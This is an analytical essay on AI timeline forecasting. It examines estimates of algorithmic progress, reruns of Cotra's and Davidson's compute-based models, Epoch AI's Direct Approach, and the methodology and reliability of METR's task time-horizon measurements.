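The published fits are enough for a worked example. Gundlach and colleagues subtract 1.9 from the loss because no model can go below that level. With C for training FLOP, what remains is 39.7 × C^(−0.067) for an LSTM and 74.9 × C^(−0.089) for an early Transformer with a good balance of parameters and data. Setting the two equal shows how much compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained with C. Dividing by C gives the Transformer's gain:

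gain ≈ 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.328

The gain is about 60x at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 280x at 10²⁰ and 1,300x at 10²².

If nobody improves on this Transformer and developers increase compute by 4.1x a year, the growth rate used in the paper, its gain over an LSTM grows by 1.59x a year (4.1^0.328). A researcher who compares each new model with an LSTM will then report algorithmic progress of 59% a year, while one who compares it with the early Transformer will report none. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in which the same series of models improves by 63% or 0% a year depending on the reference.

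A forecaster who treats the 1.59x as an independent trend will forecast incorrectly if compute growth slows. The table shows how long it takes to close a gap of eight orders of magnitude in effective compute, measured against an LSTM.

| Yearly growth in compute | Algorithmic gain fixed at 1.59x a year | Algorithmic gain tied to compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1x | 9.8 years | 9.8 years |
| 2x | 15.9 years | 20.0 years |
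| None | 39.8 years | Never |

The mistake has no effect while compute grows at its past rate, so it is hard to detect in historical data. The error accumulates once growth slows, as it may after 2027. Algorithmic progress would then slow because researchers would have less compute for experiments, as in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, and also because the methods already in use would bring smaller new gains each year.

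The choice of reference model matters even if growth in compute doesn't slow. Cotra's compute requirement assumes the methods of 2020, when developers already had Transformers. Combining it with a rate of algorithmic progress measured against LSTMs would count part of the Transformer's benefit as progress made after 2020.

### Data and other explanations

In his 2026 article, Ho agrees that scale-dependent innovations probably explain much of the measured progress, and that almost all earlier estimates, including his own, were misleading about its source. He objects to "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude, partly because the dependence on scale may change with scale. He also points out that in the year before the article, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily.

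Ho's best guess is that the algorithmic efficiency of all training, including post-training, grows 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He admits that his guess might change from one day to the next. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, although their designs are not very different. Ho thinks that better data and scale dependence both contributed to the gains, but he isn't sure that they fully explain them.

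*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measures the gains from data and from algorithms separately. Patel and Han took a public model design and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data increased efficiency 12.0x and the newest design 3.7x, judged by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Changing both increased it 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, well below the 44x obtained by multiplying the separate gains. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may help small models more than large ones, so data's share of the gains could be smaller in frontier models.

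Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, gives an even lower estimate for algorithms in the narrow sense. He thinks better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer itself and the corrected scaling rule, have improved efficiency by less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes much of the rest to data and to engineering that makes better use of particular chips. The gains from such engineering are limited because a chip can't run faster than its peak speed.

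Byrnes also warns of double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, utilization of its chips falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company could call this a 1.5x algorithmic gain, but an outsider who assumes constant utilization has already counted it as growth in compute. He suspects this helps explain why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put algorithmic progress at about 4x a year.

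To check his account, Byrnes compared GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent model that matches it on a set of benchmarks and costs $73 to train. He suggests that the 600-fold saving might come from cheaper hardware (6x), learning algorithms (5x), engineering (2.5x) and data (8x). His account can fit the total, but other ways of dividing the saving would fit too.

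Another test is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) uses it to estimate a gain of 1.6x a year with the data held fixed. That is close to Patel and Han's result and to the rate that Gundlach's earlier paper implies for models trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP. But Patel and Han's estimate includes gains from data, the competition excludes them, and only the earlier paper includes the switch from LSTMs. The agreement between the three estimates is good evidence that progress at small scale is slower than 3x a year, but not that the rate is exactly 1.6x.

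Scale dependence could be stronger than Gundlach and colleagues found. They assumed a fixed 2x efficiency gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which that gain grows with compute, one estimating 7x at 10²² FLOP and the other 20x at 10²⁰. Forethought adds that larger training runs may reveal methods that don't work at today's scale. Past progress at a fixed level of compute could therefore overstate or understate future progress.

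### Task, reference model and statistical form

The last column of the table below shows how long it would take to close a gap of eight orders of magnitude at each rate, combined with compute growth of 5x a year. The calculation assumes the two rates are independent, as most forecasts do.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | Method | Yearly gain | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Score on ten easy benchmarks | Small training runs | 1.6x | 8.9 |
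| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | Training runs | 1.7x | 8.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss on text, compared with an LSTM | Small training runs, extrapolated | 2.1x | 7.8 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on text | Equation fitted to 231 models | 2.7x | 7.1 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmark score | Equation with a slope from 12 models | 6x | 5.4 |
| Epoch AI | Capability, including post-training | Ho's judgement | 10x | 4.7 |
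| MIRI | Benchmark index, for developers catching up | Lines through the most efficient models | 16x to 57x | 4.2 to 3.3 |

Researchers have measured some of these gains directly by choosing an old method and a scale, training both the old and a new method to the same score, and counting the FLOP each used. The old method needed 44 times as much compute as the new one for image classifiers over a seven-year period, and about 15 times as much for small language models over six years. These experiments show that large gains are real, but the public ones used far less compute than frontier training runs.

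A single yearly rate for frontier AI depends on further choices. Measuring progress by benchmark scores instead of loss on text raises the central estimate from 2.7x to 6x. Using a Transformer instead of an LSTM as the reference can reduce the rate for the same series of models from 63% a year to zero. The benchmark estimate ranges from 4x to 20x depending on which Llama family is used to set the slope. It is also hard to separate progress that comes with time from progress that comes with scale in the 2024 data.

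If the catch-up rates are excluded, the estimates in the table put the date between 4.7 and 8.9 years away. A forecast that assumes slower growth in compute also has to lower the rate of algorithmic progress, and no experiment at frontier scale shows by how much.

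## What changes when the same method is given new inputs

Between 2022 and 2026, several forecasters put new numbers into Cotra's model or into models built on it. Each rerun is a rough experiment, because if a forecaster changes only some inputs, those inputs must explain any change in the forecast date. Some of the new inputs were measurements that nobody had in 2020, and others replaced Cotra's judgement with someone else's.

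### The superforecasters' inputs

Hadshar reran Cotra's model with forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on existential risks. With the superforecasters' inputs, the probability that enough compute is affordable reaches 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, compared with 78% by 2100 in Cotra's version. The superforecasters' most pessimistic and most optimistic inputs give 31% and 71% by 2100. The experts' inputs give similar results, except that their most optimistic ones give 51% by 2050, slightly above Cotra's 46%.

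By 2023, some of the superforecasters' inputs were already wrong. They expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, but developers passed that figure before the end of 2023. Epoch AI's estimate of FLOP per dollar also fell outside the superforecasters' 90% range. Cotra's hardware forecast was also wrong, but closer.

The superforecasters' long-run spending forecast failed even more clearly. A cost of $35 million that doubles every 8.4 years reaches about $300 million in 2050, their median for that year. xAI had already passed that figure in 2025 with Grok 4, which cost about $500 million.

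Hadshar quotes the teams' written rationales, which explain some of these numbers. Many forecasters took chip prices from an outdated Wikipedia article that the question cited, and so predicted future prices worse than those already available. One team thought the cost of the largest runs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Mistakes about current prices and spending therefore account for part of the 40-year shift in the model's median.

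With the superforecasters' views on the three trends as inputs, the model gives a 35% probability of transformative AI by 2070, but their own probability was only 3.75%. Their views on those trends therefore can't explain the gap. The survey's definition may explain some of it, because it required world output in some year to exceed every earlier year's by more than 15%. The superforecasters gave a 13% probability to AI that could cheaply replace all human labour by 2070, so they apparently doubted that even this would raise growth so far. But their answers were not fully coherent, since they gave growth above 15% a 3% probability by 2100, lower than the 3.75% they gave it by 2070.

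### Cotra's revision of 2022

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (August 2022) moved her median estimate for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the top ones were that she had changed her judgement about what transformative AI would have to do.

In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. Two years later she thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because this would speed up progress and the better AI that followed could automate the rest. If researchers were ten years away from building an AI scientist, getting AI developers that made them ten times faster would cut the wait to one year. A model that only has to do AI research can probably also be smaller.

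The lower bar also weakened her case for long training horizons. She had favoured them mainly because she thought a transformative model must be able to learn unfamiliar skills quickly, and training that ability seemed to require a lot of compute. A model that writes code for AI research might not need that ability. She now gave explicit weight to the possibility that developers need only scale up language models to about the size of the brain, with feedback after about one second of experience.

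Further down the list came evidence. Deep learning had not hit a wall, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters expected. She also corrected her figure for FLOP per dollar in 2020. A chip released that year did two to three times as much per dollar as her reference chip, large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had used, and developers had raised utilization from about a third to about a half. Together these made her starting point nearly ten times too low:

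2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4

This correction moves the medium-horizon anchor from 2045 to 2041 in the straight-line version of her original model. Correcting an error in a measured input could therefore account for about four of the ten years, although she put it last among her reasons for shorter timelines.

One new measurement pushed Cotra's model toward later dates. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers should increase training data in proportion to a model's parameters, rather than to parameters raised to the power of 0.8, as she had assumed. Because she sets model size by comparison with the brain, she concluded that training would need more data than she had thought. A reader objected that needing less compute for a given level of performance is hardly a reason to expect AI later. The finding raises the compute requirement for a fixed model size but lowers it for a fixed level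 of performance, and forecasters can't determine from the measurement which to hold fixed.

Cotra expected her new numbers to be volatile and named some biases that might affect them. She might revise too little, since a large change could make her earlier work look unreasonable, or too much, since most of her friends believed in short timelines and she constantly heard criticism that hers were too long. Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts lists her 2040 median as judgement-based, separately from her model's output.

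### Davidson's model of automated research

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) keeps Cotra's distribution of training requirements but replaces her fixed trends with an economic model. Davidson uses the model to forecast AGI, which he defines as AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

In his best-guess scenario, he puts the threshold at 10³⁶ FLOP with the algorithms of the early 2020s. This figure is a judgement, as Cotra's are, and lies between her medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors (3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸).

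Davidson then had to estimate how much AI could do before reaching the threshold. He guessed that AI could do 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, with 10,000 times less effective compute than it needs to do all of them. He thought this figure could plausibly be as low as 10 times or as high as 100 million times.

This lets the model include feedback. Investment raises spending on training and improves chips and algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks, including some in chip design and AI research, so chips and algorithms improve faster. AI also raises economic output, which leaves more money for the next round of training. The model assumes that once AI can do 6% of tasks, investors notice its potential and start to spend much more.

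With the best-guess inputs and no help from AI, going from 20% to 100% of tasks takes about 12 years. Adding AI's contribution cuts this to about five. When Davidson ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, the median was about three years.

Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's model with the same distribution of requirements. Automated research explains only part of the difference, because Davidson also allowed more spending on the largest training run and let developers make up for a weaker model by using more compute to run it.

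The links between the inputs involve judgement as well. In the model's code, the compute needed for 5% of tasks depends on both the threshold and the gap between 20% and 100%:

requirement for 5% of tasks = threshold / gap^1.36

Suppose a user decides that the hardest tasks need 1,000 times more compute than Davidson thought but leaves the requirement for 20% of tasks unchanged. The threshold rises to 10³⁹ FLOP and the gap to 10⁷. The requirement for 5% of tasks then falls from about 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, solely because of the shape of the curve, and investors take notice about two and a half years sooner.

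### The 2025 rerun

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a public version of Davidson's model that lets users enter their own values. With Davidson's best guesses as inputs, this version reaches full automation in about 2040. The date of 2043 is the median of many runs with varied inputs. In 2025, John Crox updated the model with newer data, in what Astral Codex Ten calls "a thorough report card".

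Crox replaced the growth rates with Epoch AI's estimates and lowered the threshold from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. For the new threshold, he put the best systems of late 2024 at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, guessed that they could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and used the width of Davidson's curve to extrapolate to 100%. Running the two changes separately and together gives four dates for full automation.

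| Growth rates | Threshold of 10³⁶ FLOP | Threshold of 2 × 10³² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's | 2040 | 2032 |
| Epoch AI's | late 2034 | late 2028 |

Alexander writes that the model's estimate for AGI is 2030 when Crox gives it Epoch AI's numbers. The new growth rates alone move the date only to late 2034. At least half of the total shift comes from the lower threshold, which rests on a guess of 2.5% that Crox admitted was hard to ground in data. He could cite tests in which AI systems matched human researchers given about four hours, and interviews with researchers about which parts of their work AI might take over, but neither measures the share of research tasks AI can automate.

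The date of 2030 is an average of three scenarios, to which Crox added further judgements about how fast growth would slow.

| Scenario | Research tasks that AI could automate in 2024 | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 2027–2028 |
| Conservative | 1% | 2035 |

By early December 2026, the aggressive scenario had clearly failed.

Accounts of the rerun also disagree about how fast effective compute grows. Crox gives about 2.5x a year for Davidson's original and about 12x for Epoch AI's data, while Alexander gives 3.6x and 10.7x. The two higher figures differ because Crox and Alexander use different estimates of growth in training compute. Crox multiplies 4x for compute by 3x for algorithms to get 12x. For the 10.7x figure, Alexander uses 3.6x for compute, which is probably the product of Epoch AI's separate estimates for chips and run length.

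The lower figures differ because Crox took 2.5x from the default settings of Davidson's model, while Alexander uses 3.6x for Cotra and Davidson together. The choice between 10.7x and 12x hardly matters, but closing a gap of eight orders of magnitude takes 20 years at 2.5x and 14.4 years at 3.6x. The choice of baseline therefore changes how wrong the old forecasts appear.

### A threshold from scaling laws

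Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, derives the threshold from scaling laws instead of a comparison with the brain. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the model's default inputs give a 70% probability of transformative AI by 2050 and a median of 2036. The defaults extrapolate past trends and do not represent the overall view of Epoch AI's staff.

A scaling law predicts a language model's loss, which says nothing directly about whether the model can do a scientist's job. Epoch AI connected the two by asking how much text a judge would have to read to tell the model's writing from a person's. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The removable part measures how much evidence each token of human text gives an ideal judge that a person wrote it and not the model. So, roughly:

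tokens needed = ln(odds the judge requires) / removable loss

If the removable loss is 0.01 and the judge wants odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs about 460 tokens to tell the model's text from human text. A better model has a lower loss, so the judge needs more tokens. The argument is that if a model's text stays indistinguishable from human text over the length of a scientific paper, the model can do the intellectual work of writing one.

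The loss and its slope are measured, but someone must still decide how long the text has to be. In DeepMind's 2022 data, removable loss falls with roughly the 0.15 power of compute. Text ten times as long requires a removable loss ten times smaller, and therefore about five million times as much compute:

10^(1/0.15) ≈ 5 × 10⁶

Choosing a ten-page paper instead of a one-page summary raises the compute threshold by almost seven orders of magnitude, about the distance between Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon anchors. A forecaster must also guess how much more text a human judge needs than an ideal one. If the human needs ten times as much, fooling the human takes five million times less compute than fooling the ideal judge.

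Another assumption is that imitating finished papers requires the ability to do research. This seems reasonable for a perfect imitation, but a model might learn the style of papers long before it can produce sound results. A model might also do useful research without writing like a person, in which case the method sets the threshold too high.

The Direct Approach's median is 16 years earlier than the 2052 of Cotra's model, but the difference may not all be due to the new threshold, because Epoch AI also used newer data on the trends. In GATE, Epoch AI's later model of AI and the economy, someone still has to choose a threshold, which is the amount of effective compute at which AI can automate 100% of tasks. According to the documentation, the share of tasks that AI can automate rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches that point.

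### Whether one parameter was to blame

In his 2026 retrospective for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that Cotra's forecast date was too late mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. He writes that she and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices but expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the true figure was 200%. He thinks correcting this one parameter would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations.

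The record to 2025 suggests that Cotra's compute trends held up better than her assumptions about algorithmic progress. Her trends put the largest training run of 2025 at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. Her medium-horizon anchor allowed for a 5.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency over the five years to 2025, whereas progress of 3x a year would have produced a 243-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of the gap between those two growth rates arose because she lowered the rate that Hernandez and Brown had measured. The rest came from relying on image classifiers, where progress was slower than most later estimates for language models.

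The proposed cure works less well, because the date depends on what happens to Cotra's 1,000x ceiling on the medium-horizon anchor's algorithmic gain.

| Change to the straight-line calculation | Date for the medium-horizon anchor |
|---|---|
| None | 2045 |
| Algorithms improve 3x a year, with the ceiling | 2045 |
| Algorithms improve 3x a year, without the ceiling | 2032 |
| Compute also grows 3.6x a year from Grok 4, with the ceiling | 2034 |
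| Compute also grows 3.6x a year from Grok 4, without the ceiling | 2030 |

As before, a faster rate makes no difference while total gains are capped at 1,000x. To reach 2032 by correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress, one must assume a total gain of about 1,000,000x. Progress at 3x a year would have passed 1,000x in the spring of 2026, which is some reason to drop the cap. But gains on today's language models may not carry over fully to the requirement for transformative AI, and no one has measured how large they can get.

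Alexander also argues that the anchors made little difference, because keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the model's output. The output is stable only because that anchor sits near the middle of the distribution. Removing the outer anchors would have just as little effect if the whole distribution were five orders of magnitude too low.

He adds that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds without being transformative. He confuses the length of a task with training horizon length, which is how long it takes to get useful feedback during training. Developers train language models largely by having them predict the next word, and these models can now do tasks that take hours. If anything, this suggests that training with short horizons can produce the skills needed for long tasks.

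The corrected date of around 2030 fits current expectations, but many other thresholds would also give plausible-looking dates. The table applies the corrected trends, without ceilings, to five of Cotra's anchors. The last column assumes that growth in effective compute slows in 2028 from 10.7x to 2.5x a year, about the rate Cotra expected after 2025.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Cotra's trends | Corrected trends | Corrected trends with a slowdown in 2028 |
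|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2028 | 2024 | 2024 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 2036 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2045 | 2030 | 2034 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2063 | 2033 | 2043 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2078 | 2036 | 2050 |

Transformative AI did not arrive in 2024, which counts against the lifetime anchor's median. The data so far do not distinguish between the other four. Under the corrected trends, a ten-billion-fold difference in the threshold moves the date by less than ten years, so a forecaster could be badly wrong about the threshold and still give a date that sounds reasonable in 2026. If growth slows, as it may given the limits on capital and chips, the same difference moves the date by more than 20 years.

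## METR's time horizons and what they measure

Time horizons avoid part of the difficulty of choosing a compute threshold. They are in units of human working time, so a forecaster can at least say what a given level means. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, set out the method. (METR later added "Software" to the title.)

### From tasks to a doubling time

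Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks in three groups. Sixty-six are single steps in software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files. Ninety-seven are self-contained problems, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take between a minute and about 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and getting a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. The other seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. All the scoring is automatic.

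METR staff timed themselves on the shortest tasks. For the others, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI models and earned bonuses for success and speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable success.

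They then ran 13 models, released between 2019 and early 2025, about eight times on each task. Averaged over the models, the success rate fell steadily as the logarithm of task length rose, and a straight line explained 83% of the variation. For each model they fitted a logistic curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × log₂(horizon / task length)))

The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the slope measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

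Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. On a 15-minute task, two doublings shorter, it is 77%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the task must be ln 4 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, which is about 12 minutes. The real models had a similar gap, with 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as their 50% horizons. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of them, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15.

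Finally, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates. The slope gives the seven-month doubling time (212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249). For horizons measured at 80% success, the doubling time was 213 days.

Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope of this line than in any single point on it. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon by the same factor, which moves the line up without changing its slope. Even if all the horizons were ten times too long, the corrected line would reach a given length only 3.3 doublings later, or just under two years.

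### What a horizon of two hours means

Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, listed some common misreadings of time horizons in a note for METR in January 2026. A two-hour horizon refers to how long a human takes to do a task, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than the human.

The 50% is also an average across tasks, many of which a model always completes or always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found the same pattern across 26 models. If only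 task length and model mattered, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Retrying a task therefore helps less than the 50% suggests.

METR times people who are new to the task, as a freelancer or recent hire would be. Kwa and colleagues checked how much this matters on a few real issues from METR's code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the staff who maintained the code, and the models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted. If that ratio applied generally, a ten-hour horizon would correspond to 33 minutes to two hours of work by an experienced insider.

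Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours on METR's tasks, but Kwa puts its horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and METR can't measure horizons at that level. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks for each range of task lengths, more than METR's 2026 suite had in total.

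Kwa still stood by the rate of improvement on software and research tasks, and by the extrapolation to a horizon of one month in about 2030. He cared much less about the exact figure for any one model. For Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the time, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over 20 hours. He wrote that he had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

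### The doubling time since 2025

In January 2026, METR released new estimates based on 228 tasks. It had added 73, removed 15 and corrected 53 others. The number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest.

In November 2026, after that suite had also become too easy for models, METR published results on new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

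| Estimate | Models used for the trend | Doubling time | From 1 hour to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 4.2 years |
| Old tasks, January 2026 | since 2023 | 165 days | 3.3 years |
| 228 tasks, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 years |
| 228 tasks, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 1.8 years |
| New tasks, November 2026 | recent models | 3.6 months | 2.2 years |

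The estimated doubling time fell from seven months to under four partly because the two estimates cover different periods. Kwa and colleagues had already seen a doubling time of about three months among 2024 models, but thought that a forecast based on so short a period would not be robust. They had built the suite of very short tasks so that they could include models back to 2019.

METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days mostly because the tasks changed. On the new suite, the measured horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days on both suites, but METR reused its old estimates for the three oldest models instead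 of rerunning them. The 95% intervals for the two estimates since 2023 overlap (129 to 211 days and 107 to 161).

The November result of 27 hours allows a rough check on these rates. Doubling every 131 days from about one hour in March 2025 would give about 25 hours by November 2026. The same rate would give 37 hours if we start from the revised estimate of 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Doubling every seven months would give about 7 hours from the first starting point and 17 from the second. The result fits the faster rate better in both cases, although METR measured it on different tasks.

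How long those tasks take people is less certain. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes them as tasks "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones. Timing a person on a 30-hour task takes most of a working week for each attempt, and many attempts fail. The task lengths at the top of the scale, where the latest models are, therefore depend increasingly on judgement.

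### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

By early 2026, the results for the best models had become sensitive to methodological choices that had hardly mattered before. In March, METR corrected a penalty term in its curve fitting that had mistakenly made every slope too shallow. The correction lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%. In a later note, METR (2026) tested how much other reasonable choices would change the estimates.

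Better performance on easy tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the estimate would have dropped to 9 hours if the model had also succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The logistic curve allows almost no failures on very easy tasks, so when a model does fail a few, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length.

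Noise in the task lengths is harder to correct. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest estimated lengths are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models.

METR's method ignores failed human attempts and treats each task's length as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. The last column of the table below shows how much each change in the horizon shifts the date at which models reach a fixed horizon, assuming the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

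| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| A different sample of tasks | often 2x in either direction | 3.6 months either way |
| Other reasonable curves | up to 35% lower | up to 2.2 months later |
| Private tasks only, for Opus 4.6 | 40% lower | 2.7 months later |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | under a month later |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | about 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% | about 2 months later |
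| A systematic error in human times as large as the spread between people | 2.3x in either direction | 4.3 months either way |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | 1 to 2 months earlier |

(The drop for Opus 4.6 on private tasks comes almost entirely from a few public machine-learning problems on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.)

None of these shifts is large for a forecast that looks several years ahead. An error that grows with task length would matter more, because it would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data. Kwa reports in his note that his colleague Tom Cunningham has a similar worry, that a systematic error in the guessed lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

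Suppose METR's figures are right for one-hour tasks but double the true value for 16-hour tasks. A measured rise from 1 to 16 hours, or four doublings, would then be a true rise from 1 to 8 hours, or three doublings. If the rise took 14.4 months, the true doubling time would be 4.8 months instead of 3.6. Over a long forecast, this difference matters more than any row in the table.

### Whether each doubling is the same size

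A straight line on a logarithmic chart suggests that every doubling is an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians at Berkeley, tested this with METR's 228 tasks and results for 26 models. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. They replaced the logarithm with a flexible function, f, which can bend but never fall:

log odds of success = ability − slope × f(log₂ task length)

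Each model has its own ability, and all the models share the slope and f. The data then determine how much harder a task gets as its length increases. The function was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes.

A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The new curves also predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's approach did, on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used. Predictions improved most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

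*BRIDGE* (2026) offers evidence in METR's favor. It estimates the difficulty of tasks from the models' successes and failures and compares it with human time. On METR's tasks, a straight line in the logarithm of human time explains 81% of the variation in difficulty. The two findings are compatible because a relationship can be strong over a range from one second to 30 hours and still be flat for a short stretch in the middle.

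Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's ability score, rescaled but not converted into minutes. The points almost coincided with METR's published horizons, and were closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on this set of tasks, with a less reliable conversion into hours.

This affects forecasts because the conversion has to hold for task lengths that nobody has tested. A steady gain in ability will produce slower growth in horizons if difficulty rises steeply beyond 30 hours, and much faster growth if difficulty levels off. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the straight line to continue for longer tasks, and they think it would be hard to build enough long tasks to find out. They do not dispute the exponential growth seen so far. A separate blog analysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't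 distinguish between trajectories*, found that four reasonable models fit METR's data equally well but produce very different forecasts.

In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis objects to the vertical axis of any such chart. He argues that claims about how fast AI is improving need an interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. No measure of AI capability has this property. Every benchmark measures something related to capability, but a one-point gain may reflect more improvement on one part of the scale than on another. A benchmark can therefore show that one model is better than another without showing how much better.

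Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch is a concrete case of what Lewis describes. But some forecasts don't need a scale of capability. The claim that a model will complete half of all month-long software tasks by 2028 is only about tasks and hours, so it will be true or false whatever the right scale is. Lewis's objection applies when a forecaster says that such a model is a certain fraction of the way to transformative AI, or expects the next five doublings to come as easily as the last five because they look the same on the chart. The only support for that expectation is the past regularity, which depends partly on which tasks METR happened to choose.

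### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who was working at METR by March, forecast the longest time horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she set her median at 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours.

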